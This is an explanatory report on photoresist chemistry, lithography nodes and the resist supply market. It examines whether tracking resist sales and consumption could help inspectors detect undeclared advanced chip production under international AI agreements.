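# Photoresist supply as evidence of undeclared advanced chip production

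## What photoresist does and why advanced chips need special kinds

Photoresist, usually shortened to resist, is a light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to copy a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A modern chip has dozens of patterned layers, and the factory, or fab, applies fresh resist for almost every one. A few Japanese companies make most of the resist for the most advanced chips, so some writers on AI governance have proposed watching resist sales for signs that a state is hiding a fab from the other parties to an international AI agreement.

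Whether photoresist supply could reveal undeclared advanced chip production depends a good deal on chemistry. There are several kinds of photoresist, each made for light of a particular wavelength, and some are used to make ordinary chips.

### One lithography step

At the start of a lithography step, a machine drops liquid resist onto the middle of a wafer and spins the wafer fast to spread the resist into a thin, even film. A short bake drives out the solvent. A machine called a scanner then shines light onto the film through a photomask, a glass plate with the pattern of one layer on it. (At the shortest wavelength in use, the mask reflects the light instead.) The exposed parts of the film change chemically, and a second bake carries the change further. A liquid called developer then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. According to *Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige,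 2023), a study for Mizuho Bank, the industry now mainly uses positive resists, in which the exposed parts dissolve.

The resist that remains acts as a stencil. The fab works through its openings to etch the material underneath, add atoms that change that material's conductivity, or deposit metal. Then it strips the resist off and starts on the next layer. None of the resist stays in the finished chip, so evidence of its use has to come from deliveries, stocks or waste.

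### Why the resist has to match the light

Older resists needed several photons for each useful chemical event, which made them too slow when the industry moved to deep ultraviolet light of about 250 nm. Chemical amplification solved this problem. *Dissolution behavior of chemically amplified resist polymers* (Ito, 2001) describes it in detail. A chemically amplified resist contains a polymer, or resin, that does not dissolve in the developer because water-repellent "protecting" groups are attached to its chain. It also contains a photoacid generator, which releases a strong acid when light strikes it. During the second bake, the acid cuts the protecting groups off the polymer. Each cut regenerates the acid, so a single acid molecule can make many more cuts. The polymer dissolves where enough groups have been removed.

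The resist also needs a quencher, a base that neutralises stray acid before it spreads into areas that should stay intact. Hinsberg and Houle (2024), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films*, modelled a typical recipe in which, of every 100 molecular building blocks, about 87 belong to the polymer, 10 are photoacid generator and 3 are quencher.

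For this to work, light has to reach the bottom of the film. The standard resin for KrF lithography, which uses 248 nm light, is polyhydroxystyrene, a polymer with benzene-type rings along its chain. Ito gives its optical density at 248 nm as about 0.2 per micrometre, so a film one micrometre thick lets through about 63% of the light. At 193 nm, the wavelength of ArF lithography, the same rings absorb strongly, so the top of the film would absorb most of the light and the bottom would stay undeveloped. Allen, Wallraff and colleagues (1995), in *193-nm single-layer positive resists*, ruled out this class of resins for ArF because they are too opaque, and *Organic Materials Challenges for 193 NM Imaging* (1999), from Bell Labs, reached the same conclusion.

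Chemists therefore built ArF resists on polymers without such rings. The acid-driven reaction stayed much the same, but most of the other chemistry changed. The new polymers became soluble through a different and stronger acid group, and one early IBM resist of this kind needed a developer about a fifth as strong as the industry's standard one. The common photoacid generators also absorbed too much at 193 nm, so chemists had to look for more transparent ones. A fab with ArF scanners cannot, in practice, use KrF resist instead.

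Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. An EUV photon has enough energy to knock electrons out of any atom in the film, so absorption depends mainly on which atoms the film contains and hardly at all on how they are bonded. Manouras and Argitis (2020), in *High Sensitivity Resists for EUV Lithography*, point out that ordinary resists are too transparent at this wavelength because they are mostly carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Deep ultraviolet light triggers the photochemistry directly, whereas EUV light acts less directly, with each absorbed photon setting off a cascade of electrons. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) links this process to blur in the printed pattern.

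A compound can absorb EUV light strongly and still be a poor resist ingredient. Holzmeier, van Setten and colleagues (2026), in *More is not always better*, tested a fluorine-rich compound that absorbs EUV well and had looked promising as a photoacid generator. They exposed it as a gas to light of the scanner's wavelength and measured the masses of the fragments. Only 3.1% of the ion signal came from intact molecules, and none of the main ways the molecule broke up led to the acid the resist needs. The test covers only part of the chemistry, because a real film also contains polymer and slow electrons, but an earlier experiment with electrons had suggested the same conclusion.

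Chemically amplified resists are still the most common type for EUV, although resists based on tin and other metals now compete with them. The EUV recipe that Hinsberg and Houle modelled uses a hydroxystyrene polymer, from the same family as KrF resin, so an order for that polymer would be weak evidence that the buyer was working on EUV.

### What water and EUV add

ArF immersion lithography keeps the 193 nm wavelength but fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer with water, which lets the optics print finer patterns. The textbook chapter *Resist Leaching and Water Uptake* explains that photoacid generator near the resist's surface leaches into this water within seconds, and the laser light can turn it into insoluble deposits on the expensive lens. Water also soaks into the resist film and can make it swell. The scanner makers Nikon and ASML responded by publishing limits on how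 fast a resist may leach.

The early remedy was a topcoat, a separate water-repellent layer over the resist. In one test from the textbook chapter, a topcoat kept leaching below the detectable level even at high exposure doses. Rinsing the wafer with pure water beforehand also cut leaching, to roughly 12% of its former level. Semiconductor Digest's *Creating 193nm immersion resists with embedded top barriers* describes the topcoat as a way to convert a dry ArF resist into an immersion resist, though it adds a coating step. Resist makers later built the barrier into the resist.

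The step from dry ArF to immersion was much smaller than the step from KrF to ArF, and Manouras and Argitis call the changes to the resist "rather minor". This matters for detection because a fab that lost its supply of immersion resist might try dry ArF resist under a topcoat. But engineers did the early work on topcoats years before anyone made 7 nm chips, so that work doesn't show whether the substitute would give acceptable results at 7 nm.

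EUV resists face a harder problem, a shortage of photons. Hassaan, Saleem and colleagues (2024) report in *Recent Advances in Positive Photoresists* that an EUV photon has 14.3 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so a beam of the same power delivers less than a tenth as many. Because photons arrive at random, a small feature that absorbs N photons on average will typically vary from that number by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N. That error is about 3% for 1,000 photons and 12% for 70.

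The molecules in the film are also arranged at random, and at a scale of a few nanometres each feature contains only a small number of them. Hinsberg and Houle describe how this makes the edges of lines rough and occasionally stops a feature from printing at all, which can ruin a chip even if only one connection is missing.

A resist maker can reduce the noise by designing for a larger dose of light, but then each wafer spends longer in the scanner. Letting the acid travel further makes the resist more sensitive and evens out some of the randomness, but blurs fine detail. Engineers call this the trade-off between resolution, roughness and sensitivity. They worked it out for deep ultraviolet resists, and Hinsberg and Houle caution that it may not work the same way at EUV. Murashige nonetheless treats it as the central problem for companies developing EUV resist.

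### Which chips use which resist

A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print: CD = k₁ × λ / NA. Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's advanced scanners, gives 0.25 as its physical limit. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, an immersion scanner, has a numerical aperture of 1.35. For a pattern of parallel lines, then, the best possible half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is:

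0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

Production stays a little above that. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* has a resolution of 38 nm, and TSMC's *Technology Leadership*, from the Taiwanese chipmaker's annual report for 2012, puts the tightest pitch for metal wiring in a single exposure at 80 nm, a half-pitch of 40 nm. TSMC's 7 nm process has a metal pitch of 40 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, a newsletter article from early 2023. That is a half-pitch of 20 nm, well out of reach of one immersion exposure. (The "7 nm" itself is a node, a label for a generation of manufacturing, and no longer measures any one feature.)

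Without EUV, fabs close this gap by multi-patterning, or building one fine layer in several rounds. The simplest version splits the pattern between two masks. The fab coats, exposes and etches with the first mask, then repeats the steps with the second, placing the new lines between the old ones. In self-aligned double patterning, the fab prints widely spaced lines, deposits a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls of film in place of each one. Further exposures cut the walls to length.

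Accounts of the patterning used in 7 nm production differ. SemiWiki describes self-aligned double patterning with two cutting steps for the 40 nm metal pitch, whereas SemiAnalysis reports quadruple patterning at both TSMC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. By the arithmetic above, double patterning is just enough for a 40 nm pitch. With either method, the fab uses more of the same immersion resist and doesn't need a new kind.

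| Resist | Light | Main use in the finest layers |
|---|---|---|
| KrF | 248 nm | Features from about 250 nm down to about 125 nm |
| ArF (dry) | 193 nm | Chips of around the 90 nm node |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm through water | At TSMC, from the 40 nm node; one exposure per layer at 28 nm, multi-patterning from 20 nm down to 7 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | Some 7 nm processes, and 5 nm and below |

Newer chips still use the older resists for their coarser layers, so a 7 nm fab buys KrF resist as well. ArF immersion resist is difficult to use as evidence of advanced production because fabs use it for both mature and advanced chips. In a 2013 interview reported in Laser Focus World's *TSMC to use ArF immersion lithography*, TSMC's head of lithography research, Burn Lin, said the company introduced immersion at 40 nm, kept to single patterning at 28 nm and turned to double patterning at 20 nm. Chips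 made at 28 nm are now ordinary products, found in cars and household electronics. ASML sells its NXT:1980Fi immersion scanner for "both advanced and mature semiconductor nodes".

The exact product might reveal more about a resist's intended use than its class does. SemiAnalysis reports that resist makers often tune their formulas to the customer, the node and even the type of feature. A supplier may therefore have a fair idea of what a given resist is for, but a customs officer would not.

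EUV resist points far more clearly to advanced chips, since it is of little use without an EUV scanner. But a state that cannot buy EUV scanners would make its 7 nm chips with immersion lithography and multi-patterning, so its hidden fab would have no reason to order EUV resist. Murashige describes this route as open to China if it accepts low yield and slow output.

### Why hidden production matters, and four tests

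Frontier AI systems need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the number is rising, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). The paper gives a figure of about 25,000 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. An agreement to limit AI development could therefore work by counting chips and tracking where they are. The count will be too low if a state makes chips that it does not report. This undeclared production could happen in a secret fab, or in a declared one that reports 28 nm chips but also makes some 7 nm chips on the same scanners.

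Inspectors would look for a signature, meaning something observable from outside that points to the hidden activity. Four tests help judge whether photoresist is a good signature.

Any fab that prints circuits with light needs photoresist, but it may have a choice of kinds. SemiAnalysis calculated that even dry ArF lithography could reach a 40 nm metal pitch with quadruple patterning, at a k₁ of 0.385. The calculation covers only line spacing, and aligning the successive layers accurately would also be a serious problem. A total lack of immersion resist would therefore still be strong evidence against 7 nm production.

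How strongly a photoresist purchase points to a hidden 7 nm line depends on how much more likely the purchase is if the buyer has such a line than if it makes only ordinary chips. If the purchase is equally likely either way, it is not evidence of a hidden line, even if the line would need that resist. An unusually large order could still be evidence if inspectors know how much resist the declared production should use.

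Photoresist shipments can serve as evidence only if someone outside the fab can learn which resists went where. Public trade figures give little of this detail. To chart Japanese resist exports to China, Murashige had to use a customs category for photographic chemicals in general, which does not separate KrF resist from EUV resist.

A state might get photoresist from sources nobody monitors, such as domestic makers, old stocks or middlemen, or adapt a resist sold for another purpose. The records of foreign suppliers would then show nothing unusual. Monitoring could miss the hidden fab and, worse, inspectors could take the normal records as a sign of compliance.

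## Proposals to track photoresist under an AI agreement

Researchers who study how to verify an AI agreement mostly want to track chips and the machines that make them. Several also mention chipmaking materials, usually briefly, and one group lists photoresist. None explains how inspectors would use photoresist records to find a hidden chip production line.

### What the proposals say about materials

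*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of rules and monitoring that would let governments stop AI training runs above an agreed size. It includes a three-tier register of goods that a fab needs to make frontier AI chips. The first tier includes EUV scanners, chip design software, inspection tools and optics. The second tier, for critical components and consumables, lists "specialty photoresists" alongside ultra-pure gases such as tungsten hexafluoride. The third tier is equipment for packaging chips.

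An international body, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would keep the register. Companies would have to declare their dealings in the listed goods, keep tamper-resistant records of transfers, and accept audits and inspections. Undeclared transfers or "mismatched inventories" could bring penalties ranging from loss of access to the goods to international sanctions. Al Ramiah and colleagues see a precedent in the US rules on conflict minerals, which rely on documents, outside audits and central registries to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold.

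They don't say which resists count as "specialty", or whether the word covers ArF immersion resist, which ordinary 28 nm fabs buy as well.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes in an appendix three ways a state could make chips in secret. Monitoring purchases of materials is part of the proposed response to each.

| How the state makes secret chips | Check on materials | Other checks |
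|---|---|---|
| A declared fab under-reports its output | Look for undeclared purchases by the fab | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; monitoring of shipments out of the fab |
| A declared fab runs undeclared machines | Look for undeclared purchases by the fab, of machines as well as materials | Inspections for extra machines and secret rooms; monitoring of shipments in and out |
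| The state builds an undeclared fab | Look for undeclared purchases in the suppliers' sales | Satellites and other national intelligence; inspections of suspect sites |

Reports from resist makers would be most useful for finding secret fabs. Inspectors can start from the buyer's own records when a fab is declared, but when it is secret they don't know who the buyer is and have to start from the sellers.

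Baker names no particular material and calls the whole arrangement "not a policy suggestion". Baker aimed to show that states could verify their chip accounts mainly with methods they had already accepted for nuclear weapons. In the appendix's overview, upstream suppliers file formal accounts only for chip-making machines, and materials come under the looser heading of procurement monitoring.

Customs records are another possible source of evidence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list customs data analysis among ten methods and say it could detect unusual movements of hardware, equipment or raw materials. Their example is a surge in imports of graphics processors, and they don't apply the method to any chipmaking material. They note that a state could evade it by making its chips domestically. A state that made its own photoresist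 could evade checks on resist imports in the same way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It is more specific about machines than about materials. Article VI calls for monitoring of "key inputs to chip production", which could include photoresist. But the accompanying notes name only the EUV lithography machine as such an input, and the article's rules on sales and transfers cover chips and manufacturing equipment. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

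*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions "material inputs", with silicon wafers as the example, as something to restrict rather than as a source of evidence. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends export controls on manufacturing equipment to keep the supply chain narrow and easy to monitor. Baker is also first author of a later report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Its ten appendices on implementation cover subjects such as network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes, and none is about chipmaking materials.

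*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into tables. The tables have rows for export controls on fab equipment, fab inspections and chip production tracking, but none for materials, even though Koopmanschap had co-written the plan that lists photoresist.

### The case against tracking materials

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists many mechanisms, including one in which intelligence agencies and an international body track raw materials and component parts. It rates the feasibility of this as medium and estimates that it would take one to three years, assuming governments want it as badly as the US government wanted security after 9/11. The paper also raises the most direct doubt about whether such tracking is worthwhile, because it is unclear whether the raw materials are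 specific enough to AI. It leaves the details to future work.

Photoresist is not specific to AI. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips. If an agreement requires states to declare every advanced fab, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it makes, so resist only has to be specific to advanced production. Resist is less useful for monitoring what a declared fab makes. A 7 nm fab that switched some wafers from phone chips to AI chips would use much the same resist in much the same amounts. Inspectors there would do better to look at the chips, since Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

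Another objection is that secret fabs are so hard to build that resist records aren't needed to find them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that building a fab anywhere near the state of the art to make untraced "ghost chips" would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a chip supply chain would also be very difficult, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and say that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs are too large and complex. They expect this to remain true for some years.

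Inspectors looking for secret fabs have reasons to track lithography machines before photoresist. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. Scanners are also large and stay in place for years, unlike photoresist, which arrives in bottles and leaves as waste. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring the chips used in AI training, suggests that countries could detect each other's new fabs through the supply chain for lithography equipment. Inspectors can also count the machines in a fab, and Wasil and colleagues suggest using that count, or the fab's floor area, to estimate the maximum number of chips the fab can produce.

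These arguments are strong when a secret fab has to buy everything new, but weaker when a state already owns immersion scanners, which it may have bought openly for 28 nm production. Tracking new equipment sales would not show what those scanners are making now. Resist purchases follow production more closely than machine purchases do, because a fab uses resist up and has to keep buying it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the protection to weaken, because a useful covert fab can be smaller and simpler as the amount of computing power that counts as dangerous falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips. They expect hidden data centres to become undetectable sooner than hidden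 fabs, since a fab that makes enough chips for a violation will be larger than the data centre that houses them.

Out of a count of 20.2 million AI chips, researchers have traced about 15.7 million to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable, so they estimate that the largest cluster that could be hidden today has roughly a million chips. This estimate depends on the count being complete, and the count would not include chips from unreported production.

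### How supplier reporting could work for resist

No proposal describes a reporting scheme for resist in particular, but Al Ramiah and colleagues and Baker supply most of the parts.

The few companies that make advanced resist would file the main declarations, reporting every sale of a listed grade. Distributors would report resales, because a bottle could otherwise change hands unseen after the first sale. Fabs would declare their stocks of resist, how much they used or threw away, and their wafer starts, the number of wafers they begin to process in a month. Reports from a resist maker inside the suspected state would be harder to trust, because they would pass through that state's government.

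For each batch, the supplier would record the product code, the class of resist, the volume, the production and expiry dates, the buyer and the delivery address. Knowing the manufacturing step would also help a great deal. The supplier may be able to report it, because fabs qualify a resist before using it in production, which means testing and approving a specific supplier's product for a specific step. Fabs would probably object to disclosing the step, because it could reveal details of their process. Baker found that nuclear negotiators were also under pressure to protect commercial secrets. One compromise would be to report class and volume routinely, and disclose the manufacturing step only after inspectors open an inquiry.

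Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest barcodes or radio tags for physical parts. A tag on a bottle of photoresist would identify only the bottle, so a fab could use the resist on a hidden production line and keep the empty bottle to show inspectors. The scheme therefore needs a way to check consumption.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have chipmakers enter each batch of wafers in a secure ledger, which regulators would compare with factory output and shipping data. They don't connect this ledger to their register of materials, but inspectors could do so with two sums for each grade of resist:

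Resist used = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − resist discarded unused

Expected use = wafer starts × coats per wafer × volume per coat

If the fab makes several products, inspectors would work out the expected photoresist use for each and add them up. A fab that keeps using more than expected may be processing extra wafers, or more advanced ones that need more coats.

An example with invented round numbers shows how accurately inspectors would have to predict resist use. Suppose that a fab declares 40,000 wafer starts a month, all at 28 nm, and that inspectors can predict its use of immersion resist to within 5%. The fab could then divert enough resist for 2,000 of its 28 nm wafers a month and stay within the margin of error. If a 7 nm wafer takes four times as much immersion resist, because of multi-patterning, the diverted resist would be enough for 500 hidden wafers a month.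 At 30 working chips per wafer, the hidden line would make 15,000 chips a month. In two months it would make more than the roughly 25,000 used to train GPT-4.

A fab could hide more wafers by making them in place of declared ones. Each hidden 7 nm wafer would then use the resist meant for the 28 nm wafer it replaced, so the excess would be only three 28 nm wafers' worth instead of four. The same 5% margin would hide about 670 wafers a month.

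The fab also supplies many of the figures. It could exaggerate how much resist had expired, or how many wafers it stripped and coated again after a mistake. It could also dispense less resist on each wafer than it declares and keep the difference, since most of the liquid flies off during spinning anyway. Inspectors would need to measure the volume per coat themselves and check stocks at short notice.

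Some warning signs would require no calculation, such as a delivery to an address where the state has declared no fab, or EUV resist going to a company with no EUV scanner. Inspectors could also look for shipments that a supplier reports but no buyer acknowledges.

Inspectors would probably begin by asking for an explanation, and even a false one can be revealing. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that a certain material was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A resist supplier's records could contradict a fab's explanation in the same way.

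If the explanation failed, the next step would be an inspection at short notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues provide for inspections of suppliers and fabs, while Baker would use challenge inspections to investigate suspected sites, including undeclared ones. Nuclear experience suggests that the agreement should specify in advance what justifies an inspection. Baker reports that inspectors may request a special inspection of an undeclared site under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, but rarely do so because in practice they first need credible evidence of a violation. Unexplained resist might not meet that standard unless the AI agreement explicitly listed it as sufficient evidence.

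The nuclear record also suggests that resist reports would work best combined with intelligence. Baker looked at four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the agency's routine procedures did not play the main role in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had unusual powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

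### Detection thresholds and tests

None of these proposals sets a threshold for how much missing resist should count as suspicious. Al Ramiah and colleagues would penalise mismatched inventories but don't say how large the mismatch has to be. For customs data, Wasil and colleagues refer only to imports "far exceeding" what declared facilities need. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection of data centres begins to fail at about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, but they give no such figure for fabs or materials.

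Baker comes closest to quantifying detection, judging that some layers of the system could detect an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. For chips at undeclared locations, that estimate covers a combination of instruments on chip-making machines, several ways of finding undeclared machines, checks that chips have not gone missing, and a waiting period before a state may destroy old chips. Monitoring purchases is only one part of this combination, and Baker gives no separate estimate for it.

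Baker also gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a year:

n = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips that a violation needs, N is the total number of chips and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the check. With 2.5 billion chips in the world, a violation that needs 10,000 of them, one round a year and a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check about 580,000 chips. The method works because each chip has an identity and a declared location, so an inspector can check that it's there. It does not carry over to resist, because inspectors can't tell from a bottle that passes today what the fab poured out of another one last month.

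A threshold for resist would have to start from the number of chips that matters under the agreement. The IAEA similarly designs its safeguards to detect "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A handful of wafers could yield that many chips, but resist records could only reveal production on a much larger scale.

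No one has published a test of such a scheme either. For AI agreements in general, Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team plans how to evade verification and another tries to catch it. Such an exercise would be fairly easy to run for resist. A cooperative fab could process some wafers without declaring them, and inspectors would try to work out how many from the supplier's reports and the fab's declarations. Repeating this with different numbers of undeclared wafers, including some months with none, would show how small a hidden line the inspectors could find and how often they raise a false alarm.

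## The companies that make ArF immersion and EUV resist

A reporting scheme for resist would rely mainly on sellers' declarations, so its reach depends on how many sellers there are and where they operate. Five Japanese companies lead the market: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical. Kodak developed photoresist in the United States in the 1950s, as Murashige recounts. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began work on it in 1962, and the other four followed.

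Every chip factory needs resist, but the market is small. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's integrated annual report, *統合レポート 2026* (2026), puts worldwide sales of semiconductor resist in 2025 at about $3.1 billion, against about $796 billion for chips. Resist sales are therefore roughly 0.4% of chip sales, and the price would hardly deter a state that wanted to stockpile it.

### The Japanese companies

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo publishes the most detail. It sells resist for every wavelength in common use, and its integrated report puts its 2025 share of worldwide shipments by volume at 29.3% for EUV resist, 14.4% for ArF and 33.3% for KrF. These shares make it the largest supplier of EUV and KrF resist and the fourth largest of ArF. Chipmakers adopted its EUV resist for full-scale mass production in 2019, according to the company's *Corporate Profile 2026* (2026).

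Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. It has Japanese plants at Koriyama, Utsunomiya, Gotemba and Aso, and others in Oregon, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. The German plant, in Berlin, makes specialised materials as well as resist. It came with a small company that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo took over completely in early 2025. The company is spending at least ¥20 billion on a new resist building at Koriyama.

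Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual filing that Japanese law requires, shows that the company holds 70% of its Taiwanese subsidiary and 90% of its Korean one. The Korean subsidiary is a joint venture with Samsung C&T, which belongs to the same business group as the chipmaker Samsung Electronics. Inspectors might want to know about such ties before they treat a supplier's records as an independent check on a buyer's.

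TSMC accounted for 33.6% of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's sales in 2025, and customers in China for 20.5%. These figures cover all its products, and nearly half of its revenue comes from developers, thinners and other high-purity chemicals. The company's Chinese subsidiary, in Shanghai, has 30 employees and sells resist but does not make it. The company's resist therefore has to be imported to reach a Chinese fab, and customs officers can record it at the border.

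Some of the records a reporting scheme needs probably exist already. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has a section for security export controls, and says it has worked more closely with the Japanese authorities since 2025 as Japan tightened its export rules. According to its filing, the company manufactures to forecasts rather than to order. Inspectors would therefore need figures for its stocks as well as its deliveries, or they could miss resist that left the warehouse without a recorded sale.

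JSR is the second-largest supplier of photoresist, with 19% of sales in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce, which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. JSR (2025) announced that its exhibits at a Tokyo trade fair in December 2025 would include resists for various wavelengths and the newer metal-oxide resists for EUV.

JSR makes semiconductor materials in Japan, the United States and Belgium. In Belgium it set up a joint company with the research institute imec to make and test EUV resist. According to imec, the production lines are at JSR's subsidiary in Leuven, and imec's EUV scanner is used for quality control. A scanner costs tens of billions of yen, too much for most resist makers. Murashige noted in 2023 that Japanese companies had to send their newest resists by air to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Belgium for testing. A small parcel of EUV resist sent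 abroad is therefore often a test sample, which makes it weak evidence of chip production.

Two more foreign plants are on the way. One, in South Korea, will make metal-oxide resist. The other will be in Yunlin County, Taiwan, where JSR plans to develop resists with TSMC and start production as early as 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*. JSR (2024) also announced a research centre for metal-oxide resist in the Kanto region around Tokyo, in addition to its development centre at Yokkaichi.

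The Japanese state indirectly owns JSR through the Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a government-backed fund. JSR backed JIC's bid for all its shares in June 2023, as The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Core Material Competitiveness* reported at the time. JIC completed its tender offer in April 2024, at ¥4,350 a share, and JSR is no longer publicly traded. Murashige explains that the fund wanted JSR to lead in consolidating Japan's semiconductor materials industry, but warns that JSR's large share of the resist market could bring it into conflict with the competition authority.

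After the purchase, Japan's government could presumably get sales records for a reporting scheme more easily from JSR than from a company with many private shareholders. But other parties to the agreement might trust those records less, because Japan would be both a party and the owner of the reporting company. Now that JSR has left the stock market, it also no longer has to publish the kind of annual filing that shows how much Tokyo Ohka Kogyo depends on TSMC.

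Shin-Etsu Chemical, a listed company better known as the world's largest maker of silicon wafers, sells both ArF immersion and EUV resist. It makes resist in Taiwan and at Naoetsu, on the Sea of Japan coast. In 2024 it announced another site at Isesaki, north-west of Tokyo. TrendForce counts it among the three largest resist suppliers, with JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo.

Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical are also listed companies with many other businesses. Fujifilm produces advanced resist in Shizuoka. Sumitomo Chemical makes resist in Osaka and, through its subsidiary Dongwoo Fine-Chem, in South Korea. Both sell ArF immersion resist and are in the EUV business, where they are smaller than the other three.

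### Makers outside Japan

Dongjin Semichem, a listed South Korean company, sells KrF and ArF resist to Korean chipmakers and has benefited from South Korean efforts to buy domestically since Japan imposed its export licence requirement in 2019. It remains far behind in EUV. The South Korean news site Digital Today reported in 2026 that Dongjin was still developing its EUV resist. According to the same article, the industry believes that fabs at the most advanced EUV level would struggle to get good yields without Japanese materials.

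Merck of Germany, a separate company from the American drugmaker Merck, is publicly traded, but its founding family owns most of it. It expanded in semiconductor materials by acquiring other companies, including the American firm Versum Materials in 2019. In lithography, it is better known for older resist grades, and for the rinses and coatings that fabs use alongside resist, than for the newest EUV grades.

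Qnity, formerly DuPont's electronics business, became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in November 2025. Its resist business is based in Marlborough, Massachusetts, and its products include ArF immersion and EUV resists. It is the main American-owned maker of conventional advanced resist.

None of these three comes close to the Japanese leaders in EUV, but a state looking for ArF immersion resist could turn to them. A reporting scheme would therefore need South Korea, Germany and the United States to take part as well as Japan. Taiwan and Belgium matter too, because Japanese companies have plants there.

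### Why the published market shares differ

JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm have a combined 72.5% share of ArF resist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026). For EUV resist, Digital Today cites a QYResearch estimate that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu had about 90% in 2025, and a media report of more than 95%. Japanese companies have about 80% of the world supply of all photoresist according to TrendForce, and about 75% according to Patel's *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (SemiAnalysis, 2021).

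| Resist | Share | Whose | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 75% | Japanese companies | 2021 | Patel |
| All types | about 80% | Japanese companies | supply | TrendForce |
| All types | 19% | JSR | sales, 2025 | TrendForce |
| All types | 26.1% | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | company's own calculation | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
| ArF | 72.5% | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | 2026 article | Tom's Hardware |
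| ArF | 14.4% | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | volume, 2025 | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |
| EUV | about 90% | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | 2025 | Digital Today |
| EUV | more than 95% | same three companies | media report | Digital Today |
| EUV | 29.3% | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | volume, 2025 | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo |

Much of the difference comes from which products the figures cover. Figures for all resist include the old and fairly simple grades for 365 nm light, in which Chinese makers are gaining market share. The ArF figure combines dry and immersion resist, although only immersion resist is a plausible sign of 7 nm production. It also leaves out Sumitomo Chemical, so Japanese companies' total share of ArF resist must be higher than 72.5%.

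Market shares by value and by volume can differ greatly because EUV resist is expensive. Digital Today gives its average price as about $1,800 a gallon, or $475 a litre. If one company sells 10 litres of it and another sells 90 litres of an older resist at $50 a litre, the first has 10% of the volume but 51% of the value. Price changes also affect shares by value, even if every fab uses as much resist as before. According to an analysis that Digital Today cites, prices for the most advanced EUV resists rose by more than 15% after Japan tightened export controls towards China in April 2025. Inspectors would want volumes, since the number of wafers a fab can coat depends on how many litres of resist it has.

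The 90% and 95% figures for EUV are harder to reconcile, since both refer to the same three companies. They may cover different years or grades, or one may be a rougher estimate. The gap makes little difference to a reporting scheme, which would cover at least 90% of the EUV market if either estimate is right.

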